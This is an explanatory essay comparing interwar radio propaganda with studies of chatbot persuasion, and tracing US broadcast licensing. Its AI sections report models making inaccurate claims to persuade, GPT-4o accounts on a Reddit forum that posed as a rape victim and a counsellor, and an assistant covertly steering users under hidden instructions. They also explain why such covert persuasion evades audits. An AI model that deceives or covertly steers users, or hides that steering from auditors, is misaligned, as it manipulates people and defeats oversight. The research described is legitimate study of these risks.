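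The backfire also indicates that the broadcasts changed at least some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other. If radio had only told people who already hated Jews that they could now act without punishment, denunciations could have risen, but it is hard to see why people in other cities would have become less willing to denounce their neighbours. The weak point is the measure of prejudice, since a massacre nearly six centuries earlier is a distant guide to what people believed in 1937. A second measure, the vote for an antisemitic party in 1924, also showed stronger effects in more receptive places, though it could not identify places without prejudice.

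### Father Coughlin and the election of 1936

In Germany the government controlled the radio, whereas Coughlin, the Detroit priest, was a private citizen who had to buy his airtime. He began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics in the Depression, blaming bankers and later, more openly, Jews. CBS dropped him after about a year, so he assembled his own network from individual stations. In an April 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans recalled listening to him regularly before the 1936 election.

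Coughlin started as an ally of Roosevelt and coined the slogan "Roosevelt or ruin". Wang classified every mention of the president in Coughlin's transcripts. In 1933 about two thirds were favourable and none hostile, while in 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none favourable. By then Coughlin was calling the president a tool of communists and international bankers, and had helped found the Union Party to run against Roosevelt.

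Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used the hill method to measure how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. The main comparison covers nearly 2,000 counties and excludes the South, where Coughlin had no stations. Of his 33 stations in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, so he had not chosen most of them for a campaign against Roosevelt.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of Father Coughlin's radio signal reduced Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points. In the most Catholic quarter of counties, the loss was 3.4 points. Most of the lost votes went to the Republican candidate, Alf Landon. Coughlin's own candidate, William Lemke, averaged under 3% across the counties, so Coughlin was much better at turning listeners against Roosevelt than at winning votes for his own party. Signals from network stations that did not carry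 Coughlin had no comparable effect, so it is unlikely that radio in general reduced Roosevelt's vote. The result is less certain for the country as a whole, because the estimated loss falls to 1.4 points when the South is included, and chance could explain it.

Wang calculates a persuasion rate of 28.1%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 46%. The rate is the 2.4-point loss divided by the 12.1-point increase in regular listening that came with the stronger signal, then divided by the 70.7% of the vote that Wang estimates Roosevelt would have won without Coughlin.

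That last figure is hard to believe. Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties, so it implies that Coughlin reduced his share by more than 12 points. But if about 30% of people listened regularly and 28% of Roosevelt's supporters among them deserted him, the loss would be only about 6 points. Wang reached the higher figure by assuming that every county had the weakest signal in the sample, when most had a much stronger one. This hardly affects the persuasion rate, which would rise only to about 31% if Roosevelt's share without Coughlin were put at 64.5% instead. The listening figure is a bigger worry, because it relies on people's memories some 18 months after the election, and Wang could match respondents to their state but not to their county.

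Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states anyway. According to Wang, he would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire, if the signal had been one standard deviation stronger everywhere.

The effect outlasted the broadcasts. Coughlin went off the air in the spring of 1940, after the broadcasters' association adopted a code that made stations unwilling to sell him time. Counties with good reception of his broadcasts in 1936 still gave Roosevelt about 3 percentage points less of the vote in 1940 and 1944. The gap shrank after Roosevelt's death and disappeared by 1972. Coughlin may have permanently changed his listeners' view of the president. But this explanation calls for caution, because the gap was largest in 1944, four years after he went off the air. The war may have turned some of the same counties against Roosevelt for reasons unrelated to Coughlin.

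Wang also found signs that Coughlin's broadcasts affected more than elections. By 1940, cities with better reception of Coughlin were more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. His signal had not predicted where the Bund's forerunner had branches in 1934, before he became openly antisemitic. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Wang added that Coughlin had less influence in counties where more people could read.

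### Incitement on Rwandan radio

None of the interwar studies measures what happens when a station tells its listeners to kill. The closest evidence comes from Rwanda, where Hutu extremists set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. At least 500,000 Tutsi were murdered in the genocide of April to July 1994. During those months RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority, made clear that the government would not punish the killers, and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims.

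Rwanda is so hilly that radio reception varied from one village to the next. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared reception of a station that incited genocide with the number of people in each village whom the authorities later prosecuted for violence, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12% to 13% higher where the share of a village with reception was one standard deviation higher. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, made no difference.

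Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, or 10% of the total, to broadcasts by the radio station RTLM. Some 22,000 of these belonged to or assisted organised militias, and most of that group took part because of reception in nearby villages rather than their own. A likely explanation is that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in neighbouring villages.

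Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that having reception does not show that people listened. Adena and colleagues could check their signal strengths against radio subscriptions, but no comparable local record exists for Rwanda. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had reception. Danning also notes that other researchers have struggled to find much connection between RTLM and participation. In his own test, adding radio reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages left out of the calculation.

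The prediction test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a real effect can be too small to improve predictions when many other things drive the violence. The objection about listening is more serious. The study would probably understate the station's influence if people walked to a neighbouring village to hear it, but if few people with reception listened, it is hard to see how the station could have influenced so many people.

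The political scientist Scott Straus concluded from interviews with perpetrators that RTLM played a limited role, directly setting off a small number of attacks and otherwise spurring on and coordinating people who were already leading the violence. Even if most of the killing would have gone ahead without the station, silencing it might have saved many lives, which matters to the debate over whether foreign governments should have jammed it.

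### How large the effects were

The table compares the interwar persuasion rates with some others. The figures for Germany come from Adena and colleagues, those for the registration card and the leaflets from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, and the rest from Wang.

| Message | Intended behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent television, Russia, 1999 | Voting against the government's party | 65.4% |
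| Government radio, Germany, 1930 | Voting against extremist parties | 36.8% |
| Coughlin's broadcasts, 1936 | Voting against Roosevelt | 28.1% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turning out to vote | 15.6% |
| Reminder card, United States, 1920s | Registering to vote | 13.4% |
| Fox News, United States, 1996–2000 | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Nazi radio, March 1933 | Voting Nazi | 9.8% |
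| Serbian radio heard in Croatia, 2007 | Voting for extreme nationalists | 3–4% |
| Posted leaflets, New Haven, 1998 | Turning out to vote | 1.0% |

The three highest persuasion rates were all for messages against a party or candidate. Broadcasts urging a vote for someone had much lower rates, including those of the Nazis, who controlled all of German radio. A plain card reminding people to register had a higher rate than five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, though registering is a much smaller thing to ask.

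Interwar radio therefore shifted election results by a few percentage points, enough to decide a close contest but far too little to explain the rise of the Nazis, whose vote share grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio was working against them. Its effect depended greatly on what listeners already believed, most clearly in the German cities. Coughlin likewise did best among fellow Catholics.

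Radio seems to have had larger effects when one side controlled it, although the persuasion rates alone do not prove this. Coughlin's rate was high even though listeners could tune in to his rivals. But Hitler's speeches changed votes only when his opponents were hardly campaigning, and once the Nazis had silenced everyone else on the air, it took only five weeks to reverse the advantage that radio had given their opponents since 1929. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help to protect a young democracy. Their figures also show that this protection did little once the government changed, because Hitler then had the same transmitters and the same power to exclude others.

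## How far chatbots change opinions, and how a conversation differs from a broadcast

Economists had to estimate radio's effect on voters decades later, using old election returns and maps of where hills blocked the signal. Researchers can measure a chatbot's effect directly by paying people to talk with it and asking their opinion before and after. In these experiments, the best models now change opinions more than champion debaters do. But when American campaigns used similar chatbots to text voters in 2026, hardly anyone replied.

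### Experiments with paid participants

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with people in Britain about 707 political issues. More than 42,000 people took part, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Their ratings moved about 10 points further towards the model's side than those of people who had no such conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

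Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also built a second model to predict which reply would move a participant most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a campaign could use this method without permission from a leading AI company. Telling the models about a participant's opinions and background added less than half a point on average.

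The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some methods borrowed from human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But focusing on facts made the claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

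The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since a model instructed to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. They more likely appeared because a model that has to produce some twenty claims in a few minutes runs short of good ones.

In a 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. David Rand, a member of the team, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations averaged about six minutes and that their effect was three to four times that of a standard political advertisement. Futurism reported that the chatbots swayed about one participant in 25. In the United States, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris swayed one in 21, and the one that supported Donald Trump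 swayed about one in 35.

Lin's team had more success with a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, an issue that divided the parties less. According to PsyPost, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points.

### Models against champion debaters

These results do not show whether a skilled person could have done as well in the same few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 18,978 text conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion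 by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using a tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and what the model would have written in their place. After eight hours with the tool, the debaters did one point better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Once the researchers held the model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take 1.7 points.

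The advantage therefore came mainly from volume. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. The gap might be smaller in a real campaign, because the debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer.

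Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with a model or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of a few pence may be weak evidence about larger decisions.

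A model's success at changing opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, models got participants to sign real petitions and give money, but the size of a model's effect on attitudes did not predict the size of its effect on behaviour.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, although he described himself in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) as "personally pretty against AI". In most campaigns that use chatbots this way, a person writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies.

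Few voters reply when a campaign's chatbot contacts them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign's chatbot drew replies from 1.7% of the people it targeted. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to the group's figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

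In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, the texting firm Vector Political gave a higher reply rate, 5% to 10%. But it also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. Both rates could be true if it texted the same voters several times.

The table estimates how many votes a chatbot would change if a campaign texted a million people.

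| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7%, the rate Tadepalli reports | 17,000 |
| Have a real conversation | 15%, the middle of Vector Political's estimate for ten or more texts | 2,550 |
| Change their vote | 4%, as in Lin's experiments | about 100 |
| Still hold to the change a month later | 40%, as with GPT-4o in Britain | about 40 |

If all 40 would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the candidate's margin against that opponent improves by 80 votes. The 4% is the least certain figure, because people who answer campaign texts differ from paid participants. They may be unusually open to persuasion or already support the candidate.

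The chatbot might be much more persuasive on an unfamiliar policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, shifted support by 21 percentage points. At that rate, the 2,550 conversations would change about 540 votes. If everyone who replied had a full conversation and nobody changed back, the total would be about 3,600 votes, or only about a third of one per cent of the people texted.

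Radio had a far larger audience. Judging by the share of Americans who remembered listening regularly to Coughlin, he would have reached about 275,000 of the same million people.

The cost advantage is also smaller than it looks. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. To persuade the hundred voters in the table at $75 each, the campaign could spend only $7,500, or 0.75 cents for each of its million texts.

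Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90%, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an AI-generated advertisement is still a one-way message and many other things can change votes late in a campaign.

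### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon and Tadepalli both think the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen. Experiments avoid this problem because participants have agreed to spend several minutes reading a chatbot's arguments. Voters at home can ignore a text even more easily than they can shut the door on a canvasser.

Voters reportedly already take political questions to AI assistants. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 such questions a week, though a firm aligned with the Democrats commissioned the research. Marketplace describes how one candidate for the board of the Denver area's regional transit district responded when chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. He got himself and his opponents listed on the election website Ballotpedia so that chatbots would find the race.

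Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the researchers' accounts changed more minds than 98% of human users did. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

A company that ran a popular assistant would already have its users' attention. To test what such a company might achieve, Velez and colleagues built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue against some users' existing views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This lasted eight weeks, during which the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. Another group used the ordinary assistant and had a single, openly persuasive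 conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. Covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

Part of the reason was that four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But allowing for this only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's remarks on basic income were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Remarks this short probably don't contain enough to change people's minds.

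Attention limits a campaign more than it limits an AI company, but the company still needs a suitable occasion to persuade. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users mostly got information rather than recommendations, and sought more of it near elections.

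Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race but much less so for a transit board election, where a voter may have no opinion and no other source of information. The experiment did not cover people asking how to vote. A company could also go beyond hidden instructions and train its model to persuade.

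### How a conversation differs from a broadcast

| | Radio broadcast | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Audience size | Up to millions at once | One person, though a system can hold thousands of conversations a day |
| Reply | None during the programme | The user can object, and the model can answer |
| Tailoring | The same words for everyone | Different words for each user |
| Cost | High to start, nothing for an extra listener | Low to start, a little for each conversation |
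| Visibility to outsiders | Anyone with a receiver in range | Only the user and whoever runs the system |

Everyone in a radio audience heard the same words, so a newspaper or a rival station could answer them once for everybody. A chatbot may give each person a different argument, and no single rebuttal will answer all of them.

In practice, the chance to reply seems to help the persuader more than it protects the user. Models are more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and users are poor at spotting false claims.

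Tailoring has mattered less than many people feared. In the British experiments, giving the chatbot a participant's background and opinions made it little more persuasive, although any chatbot that answers an objection is already adapting to the user. The greater political danger may be that a campaign could make inconsistent promises, such as lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to another, without either finding out.

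Cost affects who can take part. Coughlin had to buy time from stations, and lost his audience when they stopped selling it. Someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't depend on a station owner, but still needs something like a phone network or a social media platform to reach people.

### Who can check what a chatbot tells people

Governments and scholars could follow radio propaganda by listening to it. In 1939 the BBC set up a service to monitor foreign stations, and Princeton University opened a listening centre that recorded and transcribed their broadcasts. Opponents could answer a speech the next day. Historians can still study speeches whose transcripts survive, and Wang could not have traced Coughlin's turn against Roosevelt without them.

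A private chat leaves no public record. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a log, but it has good reasons not to let strangers read about its users' health, money and families. Firms that sell campaign chatbots told NPR that their clients do not like to go public.

Crude interference comes to light anyway. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Newspapers reported it within days. Outsiders have four main ways to look for subtler persuasion, all of them harder than listening to a radio broadcast.

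Researchers can use test accounts to pose as users and ask the same questions repeatedly. Fortune (2025) reported that a team led by Sarah Cen at MIT studied 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 American election. After Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait the team tested except incompetence.

Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. But their assistant would have been hard to detect this way. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor chatting like an ordinary user would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. It also argued against whatever each user already believed, so an auditor who averaged the answers would have found arguments on both sides. A company trying to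 win an election would push in one direction, which is easier to spot, and an auditor could ask about politics directly. But if the company targeted voters in one state, the auditor would need accounts that looked like those voters' accounts.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has run a pilot that lets outside groups study real conversations with Claude. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. This can measure how often something happens in ordinary use, which test accounts cannot. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and a model with a political slant might not detect that slant in its own conversations.

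Publishing the conversations would allow better checks, but it raises concerns about both privacy and misuse. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the contest with the debaters, partly because others could use transcripts marked with their results to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues had themselves trained their scoring model on 56,283 conversations in 2025.

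AI companies can publish their own figures, as Anthropic did with its count of election conversations. Such reports cover far more conversations than an outside auditor could hold with a chatbot, but a company that was secretly steering its users would be unlikely to report it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes tools for tracing AI-generated content. These tools can help identify a fake image, but not a chatbot that leaves out one party's best arguments.

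**Testing before release.** The main laboratories differ in how they treat persuasion. OpenAI once had models write arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView and paid people to rate them against human ones. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks before release, preferring to address it through rules on how people use its products. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic (2026) put more than 600 prompts to its models to check whether they searched the web when users asked about elections. This tests whether voters get current information but doesn't measure whether a model can persuade them.

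Independent researchers can compare how persuasive models are after release. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this by measuring them against real campaign advertisements. According to Velez and colleagues, it found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Laboratory tests can also understate the risk. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, well below the rank later reached on the real forum by accounts that used it and lied. The measures differ because one rated the writing and the other counted changed minds, but a test that does not allow lying cannot measure what a dishonest user would achieve.

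A developer also can't test every change that others might make to an open-weight model. A campaign could add a scoring system like the one in the British experiments and run the result on its own computers, so no AI company would have logs. Outsiders would then depend on voters to save their messages and pass them on, as someone did with one of the Wisconsin texts.

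## Licensing: the scarcity argument and the public interest test

Anyone with a receiver could hear what an interwar radio station was telling the public, and in the United States the government could also take the station off the air. From 1927 every American broadcaster needed a licence, and a federal commission could refuse to renew it. No official had such power over a newspaper. Lawmakers and judges justified the difference by spectrum scarcity, and their argument ran roughly like this:

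1. Only a limited number of stations can transmit in one area without interfering with each other.
2. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so some of them must stay off the air.
3. The government has to choose who broadcasts, because otherwise nobody can be heard.
4. The people it chooses get free use of something valuable that others must do without, so they owe the public a good service in return.
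5. When a licence runs out, the government may therefore look at what the station has broadcast and decide whether to renew it.

Few people disputed that stations could interfere with each other. But economists later argued that the government could sell frequencies instead of deciding who deserved them, and broadcasters objected that no official should judge what they said.

### How licensing became law

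Congress passed its first general radio licensing law in 1912, a few months after the Titanic sank, and wrote it with ships and telegraph messages in mind. Every transmitter needed a licence, but the Secretary of Commerce had no power to refuse one, as a federal court confirmed in 1923. Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, assigned frequencies and hours to broadcasters anyway. In April 1926 a court in Illinois ruled that he could not enforce them against the Zenith company's station. That July the acting Attorney General advised Hoover that any station could "with impunity operate at hours and with powers other than those fixed" in its licence (reprinted in Kahn, 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*).

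Hoover gave up the next day and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. This left 732 stations competing for 90 channels.

In December 1926 Congress limited broadcast licences to 90 days and made every applicant sign away any claim to a wavelength, so that no one could own a frequency. The Radio Act of February 1927 then created the Federal Radio Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's approval, one from each region of the country and no more than three from the same party. The commission could license a station for up to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center. It had to base its decisions on the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress borrowed from public utility law and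 did not define. The Act also forbade the commission to censor programmes. In 1934 Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which inherited both the test and the ban on censorship.

The Supreme Court endorsed the whole argument in *NBC v. United States* in 1943. The FCC had made rules against contracts that gave the networks too much control over the stations carrying their programmes, and the networks argued that Congress had meant the FCC to be only a kind of traffic officer. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that the law also gave the FCC "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He reasoned that because radio could not be open to everyone, refusing someone a licence in the public interest did not violate their freedom of speech. He added that the case would be wholly different if the FCC chose among applicants by their political,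 economic or social views.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He accepted that the government had to ration frequencies, but he thought the court was giving the FCC more power than Congress had granted. He wrote that "events in Europe show that radio may readily be a weapon of authority," though he did not think this likely in the United States.

### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the scarcity argument in 1959. His reasoning, as Moss and Fein (2003) summarise it in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, was that almost everything people use is scarce, including land. A field can't be used for wheat and parking at the same time, yet the government does not hold hearings to decide which use would best serve the public. It lets people own land, and the price determines who uses it. Coase proposed treating frequencies the same way, by defining exactly what each owner may transmit,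 selling the rights at auction, and letting courts deal with trespassers.

On this view, the chaos of 1926 happened because nobody owned the frequencies, so it did not justify letting officials judge programmes. When Coase presented the idea to the FCC, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Congress did not let the FCC auction licences until 1993, and even then it excluded radio and television, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

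Coase thought that the lawmakers of the 1920s had simply reasoned badly. Thomas Hazlett, another economist, later found that they knew property rights were an alternative. In 1926 an Illinois judge protected an established station by ordering a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from its frequency, as a court might protect a homesteader's land. Congress passed the Radio Act a few months later, before such rulings could develop into a general system of property rights. Hazlett sees a bargain in which established broadcasters got protection from new competitors and politicians got influence over broadcasters. He also suspects that Hoover let the airwaves fall into chaos to force Congress to act.

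Moss and Fein reply that the lawmakers were worried about political power. Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could still start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, "the public will be helpless to establish others". Congress also banned foreigners from holding licences, which is hard to explain as a favour to station owners because it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations. Moss and Fein compare frequencies with votes, which no democracy would allow people to trade, even though a market would ensure that everyone who valued a vote highly got one.

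Moss and Fein rely mostly on politicians' public statements, and politicians who wanted leverage over broadcasters would have said much the same. Moss and Fein admit that self-interest may have played a part. Fear of monopoly is also a better reason for limiting how many stations one owner can hold than for judging programmes. To address that fear, Congress could have auctioned the frequencies and capped each buyer's share.

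The early commission also did little to prevent concentration. It preferred a few powerful stations to many small ones. *Early Regulations*, a page on the teaching site Revolutions in Communication, reports that 23 of the 25 stations with a clear channel to themselves belonged to NBC or were affiliated with it. The FCC was tougher in the 1940s. The historian Richard John, who rejects the idea that the industry had captured the FCC, points out that the agency made NBC sell one of its two networks.

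An auction would have done nothing about manipulation, however, because a rich fraud can outbid an honest broadcaster. To use licences against manipulation, someone has to judge what the stations broadcast.

### The test in use

In a 1929 case involving the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company, the commission explained how it meant to apply the public interest test. It compared a radio station to an electricity company, whose duty is to the people who receive the supply, rather than to a telephone company, which must carry a message from anyone who pays. It said listeners in a station's area were entitled to a "well-rounded" service of music, religion, education, news and discussion, with something for every substantial group.

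A station devoted to one cause therefore had a weak claim to a frequency. "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought," the commission wrote. It called such outlets "propaganda stations" and said it did not mean the term as an insult. It would generally let existing ones stay on the air, but with worse frequencies or hours. Advertisers also used radio for their own ends, but the commission made an exception for them because they paid for the programmes. It also thought listeners could recognise an advertisement, whereas propaganda was hard to spot.

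This put unions and small parties at a disadvantage. The Socialist Party's WEVD in New York and WCFL, which belonged to Chicago's trade unions, both struggled with official scrutiny. They kept their licences after rallying national support, according to *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020), an essay against applying the public interest standard to the internet. Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* (2025) adds that both then toned down their politics. The commission also took a frequency from two Chicago stations and gave it to one in Gary, Indiana, partly so that Indiana would get its share and partly because it approved of the Gary station teaching immigrants "loyalty to the community and the Nation", which was also one-sided political persuasion.

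**Brinkley.** The commission had a much better case against John Brinkley of Milford, Kansas, who had bought his medical degrees and become rich by implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. In three half-hour broadcasts a day on his station, KFKB, he read out letters from sick people, diagnosed their illnesses and prescribed treatment. On 1 April 1930 he advised 44 patients he had never met and told 34 of them to buy his own remedies, which chemists sold by number. More than nine tenths of the station's income that spring came from his hospital and those chemists.

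The commission voted three to two not to renew the licence. Brinkley appealed, arguing that this was censorship. In February 1931 a federal appeals court ruled that it was not, because the commission had not examined any programme before he broadcast it and had only taken note of his "past conduct". The ruling still gave the commission influence over future programmes, since a broadcaster who can lose a licence over past ones will be careful about what he airs next. Within weeks, Radio Doings' *Lafount Sees Advertising Rap* (1931) reported that one of the commissioners thought the ruling gave the commission authority to restrict radio advertising in general.

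Brinkley was among the most popular broadcasters in the country, and his listeners could not easily tell that he was deceiving them. Officials could establish the danger from medical evidence without taking a side in politics. His case is therefore the best argument for the public interest standard, although a medical board or a prosecutor could have acted on the same evidence. After losing his licence, he broadcast to Americans from XER, a transmitter in Mexico, for another decade, until legal troubles and a radio agreement between the two countries stopped him in 1941.

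Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, was harder to judge. About 600,000 people regularly listened to him on KGEF, a station licensed to his church. Samples and Matzko describe how he helped expose an oil company whose executives had cheated local investors of at least $100 million. He also forced out the district attorney, Asa Keyes, who was later convicted of taking a bribe from one of the executives.

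But Shuler also bitterly attacked the Catholic Church and disparaged Jews. He accused judges of immoral acts, and when called on to justify such claims at the commission's hearing, he could say only that they expressed his own views. He once announced that he had damaging information about a prominent man and would reveal it unless he received a hundred dollars, and several people paid.

In 1931 the commission held a hearing in Los Angeles on Shuler's licence and let Lloyd Nix, a former city prosecutor whom Shuler had driven from office, conduct the case against him. About ninety witnesses testified, including dozens of people Shuler had attacked. The commission's examiner recommended renewal, mainly because Shuler used only about three of the station's 23 weekly hours and most of the rest went to groups such as the Boy Scouts. The commissioners overruled the examiner. In November 1932 the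 same appeals court upheld their decision, warning that radio would otherwise become "a scourge". The court reasoned that Shuler was still free to say what he liked but had no right to say it over the air.

The Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in *Near v. Minnesota*, that a state could not shut down a newspaper for scandalous attacks on officials. If Shuler had owned a newspaper, the people he accused would have had to sue him for libel and prove their case. The former mayor had brought such a suit over one of his broadcasts and lost. At the licence hearing, Shuler had to prove that he served the public interest or lose the station.

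Some of Shuler's broadcasts were manipulative by most definitions, and he might have lost even at a fair hearing. But the commission silenced his accurate reports of corruption along with his slanders, and gave a chance for revenge to a man he had helped bring down. Eleven years later Frankfurter wrote that Congress had not authorised anyone to choose broadcasters by their views, but the commission could come close to doing that by calling their views a private interest.

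### Pressure without a ruling

The commission rarely needed to close a station, because the owners knew that it could. *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that stations in the 1930s had to renew their licences as often as every six months. When Roosevelt took office, the broadcasters' association announced that its stations would carry any speech of his "at a moment's notice". They had other reasons to carry his speeches during a banking panic, including the size of the audience. But a commissioner soon told stations that they had a patriotic duty to refuse advertisers who defied Roosevelt's industrial codes, and reminded them that the government had only lent them their frequencies.

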